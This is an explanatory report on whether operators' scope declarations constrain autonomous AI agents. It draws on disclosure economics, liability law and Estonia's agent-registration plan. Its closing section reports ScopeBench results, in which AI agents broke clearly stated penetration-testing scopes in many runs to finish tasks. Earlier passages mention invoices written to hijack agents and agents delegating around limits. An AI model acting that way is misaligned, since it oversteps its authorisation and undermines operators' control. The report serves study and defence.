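# Whether Self-Declared Scope Statements Can Constrain Autonomous AI Agents

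## What a scope declaration is and how it could constrain an agent

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that uses tools to pursue a goal, with little human input at each step. The tools are other software and services it can use, such as a mailbox, a database, a web browser or a bank's payment system. A chatbot can explain an overdue bill, but an agent with the right tools can open the bill, look up the supplier and pay it.

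An agent usually has a developer and an operator. The developer, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, builds the underlying model. The operator, often a different company, sets up the agent, gives it tools and runs it. Lawyers call the person or organisation on whose instructions the agent acts the principal. Loosemore (2026) uses this term in *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for managers of public services and established businesses, but warns that it does not make the software a legal person or settle who pays when something goes wrong.

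A scope declaration is an operator's or developer's written statement of what an agent can do, may do or is meant to do. People expect it to keep the agent within the stated limits and to let others, such as a customer, bank or regulator, find out what those limits are and whether the agent keeps to them. It is unclear whether a declaration can do either, because writing down a limit does not enforce it, and the party that writes the declaration usually also runs the agent or sells the model.

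### The forms a declaration takes

The system prompt is the declaration closest to the agent. It consists of standing instructions that an operator places in the model's input before the user's first message. It can be one line or many pages long. Operators usually keep it private and write it mainly for the model.

An agent card is a machine-readable file in which a provider describes its agent to other agents. One well-known format is part of the Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol, which Google launched in 2025 so that agents from different companies could pass work to each other. An A2A card lists the agent's name, its network address and the login methods it accepts. It also lists the agent's "skills", each with a description in ordinary words and sometimes sample requests. An agent that needs help fetches the card and uses it to decide whether to send the task. The format does not ensure that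 the descriptions match the agent's software.

Tool and skill manifests describe what an agent uses rather than the agent as a whole. A tool manifest gives the name, purpose, and inputs of a single tool that an agent can call. Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools, a tool's author can also label the tool read-only, but client software must distrust such labels unless they come from a server it already trusts. A skill manifest appears at the top of a package of instructions for a task and describes when an agent should load them.

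Developers also publish documentation for people to read, such as product pages, usage policies and the reports that accompany new models. These describe a model in general because the developer rarely knows what a particular firm has built on it. Finally, in a registry filing, an operator submits a statement to a public body or a shared directory where others can look it up.

"Agent card" has a second meaning, closer to a product label. In *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, Elsayed and Jones (2026) interviewed ten practitioners at companies where staff without technical training were using simple tools to build agents, in some cases thousands of agents. The practitioners wanted a catalogue of the agents and their owners, and then a card for each agent. Elsayed and Jones sketch a card with fields for the owner, the developer, a risk assessment, the tools and other agents it interacts with,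 inputs and outputs, direct abilities, expected behaviours and level of autonomy. The card also has a field for "evidence of least privilege", meaning evidence that the agent can reach only the data and tools it needs.

Elsayed and Jones's most useful suggestion is to have governance software generate the card, pulling permissions and architecture directly from the platform on which the agent runs and adding new test results as they arrive. The operator would then no longer fill in some fields, but would still have to state the agent's intended purpose, because no platform stores it. The proposal is only a prototype, and Elsayed and Jones did not test whether people who have such a card make different decisions. Both work at Credo AI, a company that sells AI governance software.

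### One declaration, four kinds of claim

Suppose a company sets up an agent and declares that the agent will "read supplier invoices and schedule payments under $500". This invoice agent will serve as the example throughout. A reader can interpret its declaration in four ways.

A capability claim describes what the agent can do, and a permission claim describes which tools, data and accounts it can access. An intended-use statement describes what the operator intends the agent to be used for. A commitment is a promise about what the agent will not do.

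| Kind of claim | The invoice agent's version | What would make it false | Who could find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability claim | It can read an invoice and schedule the right payment | It misreads invoices, or its payments fail | Anyone who can run it on sample invoices |
| Permission claim | It has access to the invoice mailbox, and to the payment system up to $500 | Its login also opens the payroll, or the payment system accepts $5,000 from it | The operator's administrators, the bank, an auditor who can see the settings |
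| Intended-use statement | The company means it for small supplier bills | The company meant something else when it wrote this | The company; outsiders only by inference from documents and conduct |
| Commitment | It will not schedule a payment of $500 or more | One such payment | Whoever sees the payment records |

A supplier perhaps has the most practical interest in the matter but appears in almost none of the right-hand boxes. It sees its own invoice and payment.

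The eight words also leave much unspecified. An agent that splits a $1,900 invoice into four payments of $475 would obey the limit as written but defeat its evident purpose. "Schedule" might mean that the money leaves on Friday unless someone objects, or that it is held until someone approves. Banks and governments are more exact when they handle delegation between people. In the personal essay *Built for Delegation*, Luukas Ilves (2026), a former chief information officer of the Estonian government, describes company bank accounts on which one user may view, another may prepare payments, and only a board member may approve sums above a threshold. The Estonian Information System Authority (RIA), the state's IT agency, draws similar lines for agents in public services. Its project page, *Reason Reserve / Aruait*, separates retrieving information from performing an action, and both from obtaining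 a person's approval or signature. Permission for one should not imply permission for the next. By that standard, "read" and "schedule" need separate permissions, and the declaration omits who approves.

An agent's permission claims can be wrong even when nobody lies. According to Elsayed and Jones, agents inside companies usually run with the access rights of whoever created them. If the finance director builds the invoice agent, it may hold the director's rights, whatever its card lists. One of their interviewees, who works in healthcare, gave the example of a colleague with access to patient records who builds and shares an agent, which lets people without that access get the records by asking the agent.

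### Why "cannot" is harder to establish than "can"

A single successful run proves that the invoice agent can schedule a payment. But no finite set of tests can prove that it cannot schedule one of $500 or more, because a tester would have to rule out every invoice, every phrasing of a request and every combination of tools that might lead to such a payment.

Tests can still put a bound on how often violations happen. The usual measure is scope adherence, the share of runs in which an agent takes no action outside its stated scope. Suppose an agent processes 300 varied invoices and stays in scope every time. An agent with a true violation rate of 1 in 100 would still do this about 5% of the time, since 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049. So the test excludes, with 95% confidence, only rates above roughly 1%. As a rule of thumb, *n* runs without a violation put the upper bound near 3/*n*. A firm with 10,000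 invoices a year could therefore have close to a hundred violations even though its agent passed the test.

Even this is generous, because it assumes that the test invoices resemble the ones that arrive later. A fraudster trying to trick the agent can write an invoice unlike any in the test set. The agent may also fail a test because of a clumsy prompt or a missing tool more than any real inability, in which case the "cannot" holds only until somebody improves the prompt, adds the tool or swaps in a newer model.

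The claim has stronger support if the payment system rejects every request of $500 or more that carries the agent's login, because the model's behaviour then matters much less. An auditor can read the setting and try to get past it. In effect, the operator has replaced a claim about capability with a claim about permission, which is easier to check. But the auditor still has to know every way the agent could cause a payment. Practitioners told Elsayed and Jones that they worry about chains in which a company's agent contacts a third party's agent, which has access to a fourth party's systems that nobody authorised. An invoice agent that cannot pay $5,000 itself might be able to ask another agent to make the payment.

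Intended-use statements raise a different problem because they describe a state of mind. If the company sincerely intends its agent to pay small supplier bills and the agent sends $40,000 to a stranger, the statement is still true. It was false only if the company was insincere when it wrote it, for example because it always planned to run the whole payroll through the agent and chose the modest description to avoid questions. An outsider would have to show this from internal messages, sales material that promised something else, or a payment limit that made no sense for small bills. Intentions also change, so a filing that was accurate in March may no longer match the company's plans by October. An operator who wants a statement that is hard to prove false will therefore prefer "intended for" to "will not".

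### Four routes from words to behaviour

A declaration might constrain an agent in four ways: the agent reads it as an instruction, software enforces it, outsiders use it to choose an agent or check its behaviour, or the law penalises the operator if the declaration is false.

Instruction is the most direct way to constrain an agent, but it works only if the text reaches the model's input. The system prompt is part of that input and a registry filing normally is not, so filing the company's eight-word statement would not change the agent's next action. Most agent cards are also outside the input, because they are written for other agents to read. An operator can paste the filed text into the system prompt, but then only the pasted copy instructs the agent, and the two versions can diverge without anyone noticing. A limit in the prompt also shares the input with everything else the agent reads,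 which for an invoice agent includes text written by strangers who want their invoices paid.

Enforcement does not depend on the model's cooperation. Either the operator or the organisation receiving the agent's requests can build the limit into its own systems. Loosemore favours the receiving end and proposes three checks for every request of any consequence. The service should verify the digital signature of whoever runs the agent, check that the person's permission covers this exact action and has not expired, and apply its own limits, such as a spending cap or asking the person again before anything irreversible. He argues, "A well-behaved agent stays within its permission anyway. A hijacked one won't." Kratt Nation, a paper by an Estonian working group, similarly proposes placing an agent's limits in the systems that receive its actions, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Kratt Nation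 paper puts the AI agent’s leash in the receiving system*.

Company executives seem to want this too. Of the 370 Elsayed and Jones surveyed, 80.2% rated automated safeguards that block an agent when it breaks policy as critical or highly critical, and 76.1% said the same of audit trails. A vendor collected these ratings, which reflect what executives say they want and don't show how many of their companies have such safeguards running.

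Enforcement limits the wording a declaration can use, though. Software can compare an amount with a limit of 500, and it can check a payee against a list of suppliers if someone maintains the list, but it can do very little with "for ordinary business purchases". Where enforcement does work, the setting in the payment system stops the payment, and the declaration either served as the specification for that setting or describes it afterwards. If the two disagree, the system follows the setting.

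A declaration can also constrain an agent through outside readers, though this route is slower and less certain. A bank might refuse to deal with an agent whose declaration is too broad, a customer might choose a competitor's agent, and an auditor might compare the declaration with the payment records. Each reader must find the declaration, understand it, have a reason to believe it and be able to act on it. Xu (2026) observes in *OpenAgenet*, a design for an open registry of agents and tools, that a description alone does not establish who controls an agent, what it has authority to do or whether it is fit to use. The design therefore separates identification, registration, publication and discovery, and leaves further verification to whoever is about to call the agent. Xu presents the architecture as still evolving and has not yet shown that it works broadly across organisations.

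The remaining way a scope declaration could constrain an agent is through legal liability for misstatement. This is responsibility for a false or misleading statement, as distinct from responsibility for the harm an agent does. An invoice agent that pays $450 to a fraudster causes harm while staying within its $500 commitment. If it pays a genuine $5,000 bill on time, it breaks the commitment without harming anyone. Misstatement liability matters most under self-attestation, where a company meets a legal requirement by stating that it meets it, because the threat of a penalty has to substitute for prior outside checking.

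A penalty falls on the operator and affects the agent only through what the operator does in response. A worried operator may set the $500 cap in the payment system. It may also rewrite the declaration as "assists with accounts payable", which is very hard to falsify and gives the reader almost no information.

### Who runs an agent, and what it does: Estonia's agent code

Outside readers and courts both need to know whose agent they are dealing with. A service's operator can know this without knowing what the agent will do, and Estonia's plan to register agents shows how easily people confuse the two.

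Every resident of Estonia has a personal code, the *isikukood*, which state registers, banks and pharmacies use to link records to that person. The code is public, "an address, not a lock" in Ilves's words, and security comes from the ID card or phone app and its PINs. In June 2026 an advisory board to Prime Minister Kristen Michal agreed to create comparable codes for AI agents. In its announcement, *Prime Minister Michal* (2026), the Estonian Government promised agents with limited powers that others could verify and audit. A person could specify whether an agent may only view data, prepare a document, draw up a payment or act within a financial limit. These permissions would be close to the invoice agent's declaration, in a form that the receiving system could enforce.

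In August, Ilves described the design then under discussion. A person would request a second code, in the same format as their first but from a visibly different series, and a separate register would link it to them. Mandates attached to the code would record who grants authority, to whom, for what and until when, and only these mandates would set any limits. He stresses that the linked identity "is not the agent itself". Someone might run dozens of agents in dozens of versions on a given day, and needs one identity that all of them can act through, however often the software changes. This is sensible engineering, but it means the code can't show how an agent will behave, since it stays the same when the owner replaces a careful agent with a reckless one.

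By October the plan was narrower. Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia’s AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026) describes a draft under which only individuals could register at first, with one agent each, so the company with the invoice agent could not have registered it. Authorities could look up on whose behalf an agent was acting.

Cybernetica, an IT company that helped design Estonia's digital state, sent the government 11 pages of criticism, calling the draft incomplete, contradictory and potentially dangerous if adopted unchanged. Arne Ansper, a development manager there, said that registration alone would not make an agent secure. He said an agent would also need authentication and a means of signing as strong as those of the national ID card. If its security were weaker and users gave it broad authority, the whole system could become less secure. Estonia's data protection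 regulator questioned what an entry in the register could prove, according to ComplexDiscovery. No ministry approved the draft by the deadline, and the State Chancellery was the only government body that did.

Liina Vahtras, the minister responsible, described the purpose more narrowly, saying the codes would give agents no identity of their own and would help people distinguish themselves from machines acting in their name. According to Teige's *Estonia's Code for AI* (2026), the cabinet approved the bill on 12 November 2026 as an amendment to the Public Information Act. *Правительство одобрило создание кода для ИИ-агентов, вызвавшее критику* (2026), in the business newspaper Деловые ведомости, reported that the stated aim was still wider than the minister's account. It was to distinguish a person's actions from an agent's and also to guarantee that the agent's actions are safe, controllable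 and tied to a particular person. Supporters called the plan bold, and critics called it a PR stunt. A register can tie an agent's actions to a person, but safety and control would have to come from other measures.

Even then, an agent can be linked to a person only if it presents its code. Loosemore points out that many agents work inside the user's own browser or phone, so a service receives the same cookies and account details as it would from the customer. He advises services to treat a valid login as evidence that someone controls the account, but no longer as proof that a human pressed the button. For agents that do identify themselves, a public service would still need a way to verify what each one may do. RIA's project, which has a budget of €1 million and runs until April 2028, is meant to work that out.

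## Theory: when a self-written statement is worth believing

An operator that describes its own agent usually wants something from the reader, such as a contract, a place in a registry or access to a payment system. Economists have studied such statements since the early 1980s, mostly between sellers and buyers. In their models, the reader knows what the speaker wants and allows for it. How much the reader can still learn depends mainly on whether anyone can check the statement and on what the speaker loses by making a false one.

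### Cheap talk

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker gives up nothing by making it and nobody can check it. The skill descriptions on an agent card are close to cheap talk, since nothing in the A2A format ensures that they match the software.

The standard model comes from Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). A speaker who knows something the reader doesn't sends a message, and the reader then takes an action that affects them both. Suppose a bank wants to set the invoice agent's payment limit at the largest payment the agent handles reliably. The operator knows this figure, but the bank knows only that it lies between $0 and $1,000, with every value equally likely. The operator wants a limit $100 above the true figure, because a higher limit saves its staff work and the bank bears some of the losses.

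If the bank believed exact figures, every operator would add $100, and the bank would soon stop believing them. Broader statements can remain believable. If operators can say only "low" (below $300) or "high" (above $300), the bank sets the limit at the middle of the stated range, either $150 or $650. An operator whose true figure is $300 wants a limit of $400, halfway between the two, so it gains nothing by switching words. Operators below $300 prefer the lower limit and those above it prefer the higher one, so all of them tell the truth. When operators want limits $100 above their true figures, no finer scale works. If they want $250 or more above, even "low" and "high" are no longer believable, and the bank does best to ignore what operators say and set a limit of $500 for everyone.

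Crawford and Sobel proved that this pattern is general. In their model, the speaker reveals only which interval the truth lies in, and under some further assumptions the reader does better as the two sides' preferences become more alike. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes *Cheap Talk* (2024), full honesty is possible when speaker and reader want the same thing, and the reader learns nothing when one side's gain is the other's loss.

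The notes also cover a speaker who wants the same outcome whatever the truth is, such as an operator that wants its agent in a registry however the agent behaves. Such a speaker's messages can carry information only if the speaker has no preference among them. Once one phrase gets agents admitted and another does not, every operator will use the first. A card that a company writes for its own security team is more believable, because the company itself will be harmed if the card misleads the team.

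### Claims that others can check

A self-written statement is much more likely to be worth believing if the speaker can be vague or silent but cannot lie. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gives the example of a diamond seller who guarantees the stone's weight, which any buyer can check with a scale. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, describes a salesman who can conceal data but cannot misreport it, perhaps because of truth-in-advertising laws.

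Suppose five operators sell invoice agents. A customer who knew each agent's quality would pay $100 a month for the best, and $80, $60, $40 and $20 for the others. Each operator can prove its agent's quality for free.

If all five operators stay silent, the customer offers the average, $60. The operator of the $100 agent therefore proves its quality and collects $100. The other four agents average $50, so the operator of the $80 agent discloses too. That leaves an average of $40, so the $60 agent's operator discloses. The last two average $30, so the $40 agent's operator also discloses. Only the $20 agent's operator stays silent, and the customer can work out what that agent is worth. Economists call this process unraveling.

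Vague statements unravel in the same way. Grossman imagines a seller of boxes that hold up to 100 apples. If the seller promises at least six apples, a rational buyer concludes that the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. Milgrom calls assuming the worst that a statement allows "extreme skepticism", and the seller's best response to it is to disclose everything. By this reasoning, a bank that reads "payments under $5,000" should plan for payments of $4,999.

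Milgrom's version also makes the demanding assumption that the buyer can tell when the seller is holding something back. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) lists eight assumptions behind the basic result, and agent declarations violate most of them.

| Assumption | Do agent declarations meet it? |
|---|---|
| Products differ along one clear scale of quality | No. An agent can be accurate and still hold far too many permissions |
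| Sellers know their own quality fully, and buyers don't | No. Operators cannot test every input |
| Disclosure is free | Mostly not. A card is cheap to write, but good tests are expensive |
| Rival sellers do not react strategically to one another | Depends on the market |
| Buyers will pay for any improvement | Not where the reader can only admit or refuse |
| Buyers all want the same thing | No. A bank wants low limits and a supplier wants its money |
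| Buyers draw the right conclusion from silence | Doubtful |
| Everyone knows how quality varies across the market | No. Agents are new, and their makers change them often |

Operators' ignorance about their own agents is probably the biggest obstacle to unraveling. *Certification Design with Common Values* summarises a result by the economist Ronald Dye: if some sellers don't know their quality, sellers who know that theirs is low can hide among them. Suppose the example also includes five operators who have never tested their agents, and that these agents are worth $60 on average. The operators of the $20 and $40 agents can now stay silent and pass for untested. The silent group's agents are worth about $51 on average, so both operators earn more than they would by telling the truth. Nobody can expose them, because an operator that has no test results cannot prove it. *Disclosure Games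 with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) identifies a common cause of failed unraveling as uncertainty about how much evidence a speaker has, combined with the speaker's inability to prove a lack of it.

Yes-or-no decisions also weaken the pressure to disclose, a problem that *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) analyses. Suppose a registry admits any agent that it expects to be worth at least $50. If all five of the original operators stay silent, the registry expects each agent to be worth the average, $60, and admits them all. The operator with the best agent therefore has no reason to prove anything.

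*Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) shows that a disclosure cost prevents unraveling only if it offsets the benefit of disclosing. If proof costs $5 in the five-operator example, the top four still disclose. If it costs $15, the operator of the $40 agent would keep only $25 after proving its quality, less than the $30 it can get by staying silent along with the operator of the $20 agent.

Dranove and Jin suggest that patients may stubbornly believe their own doctors are above average when no ratings exist, and laboratory experiments have found that readers are less suspicious of silence than the theory requires. An agent that picks other agents by matching the words on their cards may draw no conclusion from a missing field.

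When a claim is too costly to verify, Grossman suggests that the seller can instead promise to pay if some easily observed event occurs, as a carmaker does when it guarantees against breakdowns. The invoice agent's operator cannot prove that the agent will never schedule a payment of $500 or more, but it can promise to refund any such payment, and the bank's records will show whether one happened. In Grossman's model, a rational buyer treats anything less than a full warranty as a sign of poor quality. Grossman was surprised that sellers don't use warranties more often. The value of an operator's warranty also depends on the operator's ability to pay.

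### How large a penalty must be

Most real statements fall between cheap talk, where lying carries no penalty, and Grossman's diamonds, where lying is impossible. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (2008) models a speaker whose penalty for lying grows with the size of the lie. Almost every speaker therefore claims to be somewhat better than it is, and readers mark the claims down. A speaker who told the truth would be underrated, because readers would mark its claim down too. Claims move closer to the truth as the penalty rises, and when the penalty becomes very small, everyone claims to be the best.

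How expensive does a lie need to be? The usual starting point is a rule that Polinsky and Shavell (1984) use in *Optimal use of fines and imprisonment*: people do a harmful thing if their private gain exceeds the sanction they expect. Lying therefore does not pay when

*p* × *F* > *G*,

where *p* is the chance of detection and punishment, *F* is the penalty and *G* is the gain.

Suppose a large customer insists on a $500 limit, and the invoice agent's operator can earn an extra $50,000 by falsely declaring that its agent has one. With a penalty of $1 million, lying loses money on average once the chance of detection exceeds 5%. But if the operator is a small company with only $100,000 to lose, a court cannot collect more than that, and the chance of detection must exceed 50% to make lying unprofitable. A company with only $40,000 to lose would still profit even if detection were certain,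 provided it had already spent the $50,000. If the court can also recover the gain, the first two thresholds fall to just under 5% and to one third.

Even a 5% chance of a penalty for a false declaration can be hard to reach. If a regulator audits one operator in ten, auditors detect half of the false declarations they check, and four in five detected cases end in a penalty, the chance is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 4%. It would be lower still for an insincere statement of intended use, because outsiders can rarely disprove one.

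Economists call an operator "judgment-proof" if it has too few assets to pay for the harm it might cause. Insurance alone does not solve the problem. *The judgment proof problem* (Shavell, 1986) considers someone with $30,000 who could cause $100,000 of harm. Seven-tenths of the premium for full cover would pay for liability that this person would never have to bear, so buying little or no insurance may be rational. *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (Shavell, 2004) examines rules that let people take part in a risky activity only if they have enough money or cover. These rules can improve behaviour, but they also keep out some people with few assets who ought to take part. For AI agents, the people kept out would probably be small firms and individual developers.

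### Why penalties alone lead to vague declarations

The deterrence condition describes an operator that knows its declaration is false. An operator may also sign in good faith, only for its agent to act outside the declaration. It can reduce this risk by improving the agent or rewording the declaration.

Let *D* be the set of actions the operator declares and *T* the set of actions the agent takes. The agent keeps to the declaration if every action it takes is in the declared set (*T* ⊆ *D*). If the operator replaces *D* with a wider set *D*′ that contains *D*, any *T* that fits inside *D* also fits inside *D*′, so the chance of a violation stays the same or falls. But the reader learns less, because the wider declaration rules out fewer actions. If the operator declares every possible action, the agent cannot break the declaration, and the reader learns nothing from it about what the agent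 will do.

This holds for limits (permissions, intended uses and commitments), but capability claims become easier to disprove as they get broader. "It can read any invoice in any language" is much easier to disprove than "it can read typed English invoices."

Suppose the invoice agent has a 2% chance each year of scheduling a payment of $500 or more. With a 5% chance of detection and a $1 million penalty, declaring that it only schedules payments under $500 costs its operator an expected $1,000 a year. If the chance of a payment of $5,000 or more is 0.2%, declaring a $5,000 limit instead costs $100 a year. Declaring that the agent "assists with accounts payable" costs nothing, because it sets no limit. An operator who considers only liability will choose that last wording, and a larger penalty strengthens the incentive to do so.

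Sceptical readers could prevent this by treating anyone who is vague as the lowest type that the claim allows. Readers have to do this themselves because, in Kartik's model, a vague claim that includes the truth is penalised no more than the exact truth, so penalties for lying don't discourage vagueness. A bank that gives the "accounts payable" agent the same access as the "under $500" agent removes the operator's main reason to be specific.

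A statement can also be vague because it is too long. Grossman warned that when the law requires sellers to disclose everything material, buyers can search for an omission after any bad outcome and sue. Sellers protect themselves by disclosing so much in advance, much of it irrelevant, that the disclosures no longer reveal quality. A forty-page usage policy that mentions every conceivable failure would protect an agent's developer in the same way.

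A penalty for false statements also leaves statements that are true but misleading. An operator could call an agent "read-only" because it changes no files, although it can send what it reads to an outside search engine. Bertomeu and Cheynel (2026), in *Truth and Deception*, model a speaker who must use words that fit the facts imperfectly. The speaker chooses a report *r* to maximise

*P*(*r*) − (*c*/2)(*r* − *s* − *x*)² − (*e*/2)(*P*(*r*) − E[*θ*|*s*])².

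*P*(*r*) is the reader's estimate of the true state *θ* after seeing the report *r*, and the speaker wants it to be high. The speaker's information is *s*, and *x* is the error the official vocabulary adds, so *s* + *x* is the literally correct report. The weight *c* sets the penalty for departing from literal truth, and *e* sets the penalty for leaving the reader with an estimate that differs from the speaker's.

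Raising *c* reduces exaggeration but makes reports less informative, because speakers stick to the official words even when they fit badly. Raising *e* makes reports more informative but also more exaggerated, though readers expect the exaggeration and correct for it. Of the penalties that get close to full disclosure, those that burden speakers least combine a heavy penalty for misleading readers with some tolerance for literal untruth. A regulator applying this result would penalize an operator less for ticking the wrong box but leaving readers with an accurate picture than for ticking the right box and misleading them. It would also have to establish what readers believed, which is harder than comparing a declaration with a payment log.

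### What makes a narrow declaration worthwhile

Required fields take the choice of wording away from the operator. A form might require the largest single payment, the largest daily total, the list of permitted payees and the person who approves exceptions. The daily total would expose an agent that splits a $1,900 invoice into four payments. "Assists with accounts payable" would fill none of these fields, and a blank is easy to see. Grossman similarly argues in a footnote that if a few specific facts matter, buyers can ask for them, and that a general duty to disclose is useful mainly where buyers don't know what to ask.

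Readers should choose the fields in a scope statement. Milgrom studies a buyer who can absorb only *k* of the available facts, and finds an equilibrium in which the seller always reports the *k* most favourable. A bank that reads five lines about each agent will get the five most favourable unless it sets the questions. The drawback of fixed questions, which Dranove and Jin find in theoretical work on quality ratings, is that sellers may improve what the form measures and neglect the rest.

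The fields can be fairly coarse. *Coarse Grades*, a theoretical paper on certification, finds that pass-or-fail results can give the public more information overall than exact scores, because mediocre candidates who would avoid an exact score will take a pass-or-fail test. A registry with a few payment bands might therefore attract more honest filings than one that requires exact dollar amounts.

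Charging operators for declaring a broader scope, through a fee, an insurance premium or a security deposit, would change their incentives more directly. *The Agent Economy* (2026) proposes running agents on blockchains and eventually requiring them to carry insurance or post cryptocurrency as collateral, with more collateral required from agents that have a poor reputation. The proposal is speculative and does not link the amount to declared scope, but a registry could do so. Collateral would also help with judgment-proof operators, because the money is set aside before anything goes wrong.

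The table adds illustrative charges to the earlier example.

| Declaration | Expected penalty | Charge for breadth | Total | Total with a $10 million penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payments under $500 | $1,000 | $200 | $1,200 | $10,200 |
| Payments under $5,000 | $100 | $1,500 | $1,600 | $2,500 |
| "Assists with accounts payable" | $0 | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |

With these charges, the narrow declaration costs the operator the least. But if a legislature raises the penalty tenfold and leaves the charges unchanged, the operator switches to the $5,000 limit, so the penalty and the charges have to rise together.

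Operators may also be tempted to declare less than the agent needs in order to avoid questions. Tying access to the declaration discourages this. If the payment system takes its limit from the declaration, an operator that declares $500 gets an agent that can pay no more than that. The declaration also has to be specific, because nobody can turn "accounts payable" into a setting. On its own, tying access to the declaration would encourage operators to ask for more access than they need, so it works best with a charge for breadth.

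### Liability for an agent that its operator cannot predict

So far the operator has been strictly liable, meaning it pays whenever someone detects a false declaration, even if it was careful and honest. Under negligence, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care to make the declaration accurate. Under a knowledge-based standard, it pays only if it knew the declaration was false or, in some versions, ignored an obvious risk that it was.

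Suppose a $600 test would let the operator fix some faults and cut the yearly chance of a payment of $500 or more from 2% to 0.5%. Under strict liability, with a 5% chance of detection and a $1 million penalty, skipping the test costs an expected $1,000. Running it costs $850, which is $600 for the test plus $250 in expected penalties, so the operator runs it. Under negligence, the operator also runs the test if courts regard it as reasonable care, and then owes nothing for any remaining violations. Under a knowledge-based standard, an operator that skips the test owes nothing, while one that runs it spends $600 and may learn something that makes it liable.

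Escudé (2023), in *Covert learning and disclosure*, finds this preference for ignorance in a more general model. When a speaker has limited ability to misreport its findings, it influences the reader by choosing what not to find out, and no deception occurs. Dranove and Jin describe a similar effect of compulsory disclosure, in which a drug company limits its studies of side effects because it would have to publish the results. A knowledge-based standard avoids the pressure towards vagueness, but it lets an operator safely sign a narrow, attractive declaration because the operator has never checked whether the agent keeps to it. For the reader, such a declaration is not much better than cheap talk.

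Negligence depends on what the operator should have foreseen. Most of the legal writing on AI and fault concerns harm, but false statements raise the same difficulty. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) points out that an agent may make hundreds of decisions after one prompt, and that its user can foresee only some of them, such as the steps a task plainly requires. It predicts that negligence will become more useful as the typical failures of agents become common knowledge.

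Courts can also look at what the operator did beforehand. *Operational Agency* (2026) argues that a developer's failure to test its system against deliberate attacks would be strong evidence of carelessness. It adds that an AI system's internal risk assessments can supply the numbers for the Hand formula, an American legal rule that treats a precaution as reasonable if it costs less than the expected harm it prevents. If a payment outside the declaration would cause a $100,000 loss, the $600 test prevents an expected loss of $1,500, so skipping it is negligent under the formula.

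Strict liability avoids these inquiries. American product law adopted it in the twentieth century partly because injured people struggled to prove a manufacturer's negligence. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes how courts later moved back towards negligence for faulty designs and warnings, but argues that true strict liability is still workable for AI systems where nobody can identify fault. *Acting with AI* (2026) generally favours reconstructing how a person and an AI system planned an action together, but accepts that strict liability compensates victims better when the evidence to do so is missing.

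An operator with only $100,000 to lose skips the $600 test under all of these standards, because its expected penalty for the narrow declaration is $100 a year. A legal cap on damages has a similar effect, according to Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*. They also argue that negligence can lead to less care than strict liability.

The main objection to strict liability is that it punishes honest mistakes. An operator might test its agent on 300 invoices, see no violations, sign in good faith, and then pay the same penalty as a fraudster after one bad payment. Besides being unfair, this could push careful operators to leave the market or write vague statements, without deterring those who plan to disappear before anyone sues.

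Defenders of strict liability reply that the payment is a cost of running the agent and implies no blame. Shavell (2005) shows that people who are liable for the harm they might cause, and have enough assets to pay for it, take part in a risky activity only when the benefits exceed the expected harm, and then take the right amount of care. For this to work, the penalty has to match the harm, adjusted for the chance of detection. If a false declaration causes a $5,000 loss and the authorities detect one case in twenty, the penalty should be $100,000, so $1 million is ten times too high.

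The honest operator can also choose wording that stays true whatever the agent does next, such as "in 300 test invoices, the agent never scheduled a payment of $500 or more". This lets the reader judge the remaining risk. A customer that wants a guarantee can pay extra for one.

In Bertomeu and Cheynel's model, penalties aimed at statements that are both untrue and misleading can keep communication informative at little cost to the speaker. A regulator could therefore impose a small penalty for any false declaration and a large one only when the false declaration also misled readers. An operator that published its test results beside its declaration would have a good defence against the larger penalty.

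## Experiments: whether agents obey a stated scope

An operator that might be liable for a false declaration needs to know whether its agent will keep to the declared limits. The easiest precaution is to put those limits in the agent's instructions, which is also the most direct of the four ways a statement can affect behaviour. Researchers can test whether this works by giving an agent the same job with and without a stated scope and comparing what it does.

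Two such tests from 2026 seem to contradict each other. In one, agents broke a clearly worded scope in 13% to 66% of runs, depending on the model. In the other, three agents each did 128 tasks under a stated scope and never tried to leave it. The results most likely differ because the agents that broke the scope had no other way to finish their tasks, while those in the second test did.

### ScopeBench: tasks that agents cannot finish within scope

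Clients hire penetration testers to look for security weaknesses in their systems. The contract lists what a tester may touch, and one who goes further may be committing a crime. *ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents respect such limits. Its authors all work at dreadnode, an AI security company.

ScopeBench has 30 tasks in simulated web applications. In each, the agent must confirm a reported weakness by retrieving a secret code, which it can get only by doing something the scope forbids. In one task, the agent has an ordinary user's account on a helpdesk and must find out whether that account can read a code in a restricted ticket. The scope allows the agent to try to open the ticket but not to change the ticket's owner. An agent that stops after failing to open the ticket has done everything it is allowed to do.

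Eight models attempted every task three times with no restrictions, three times with the scope stated in a short, casual message, and three times with it stated in a formal brief. That makes 2,160 runs, 1,440 of them under a stated scope.

In runs with a stated scope, an agent that hands in the right code must have violated the scope to get it, because the software generates a new code for each run. A script detected the right code in 227 of these 1,440 runs.

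A failed run does not prove that the agent stayed in scope, because the agent may have crossed the boundary without obtaining the code. Caldwell and colleagues therefore used a model, Claude Sonnet 5, as a second grader to read the full record of every scoped run that the script had not caught. To report a violation, the grader had to identify the action that broke the scope and the clause it broke. It reported violations in 331 more runs. In 46 of these, the agent had obtained the code but never handed it in. Caldwell and colleagues often saw models recognise that they had gone out of scope and then look for a permitted way to get the code until they ran out of turns. In the other 285 runs, the agent crossed the boundary but did not obtain the code.

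The table lists the models from most to least capable. All figures are percentages of runs.

| Model | Completed with no restrictions | Proved violations under scope | Scope adherence | Adherence, corrected for judge's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81.1 | 9.4 | 70.0 | 77.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.1 | 32.2 | 34.4 | 38.1 |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 67.8 | 23.3 | 42.8 | 47.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 54.4 | 18.9 | 55.0 | 60.8 |
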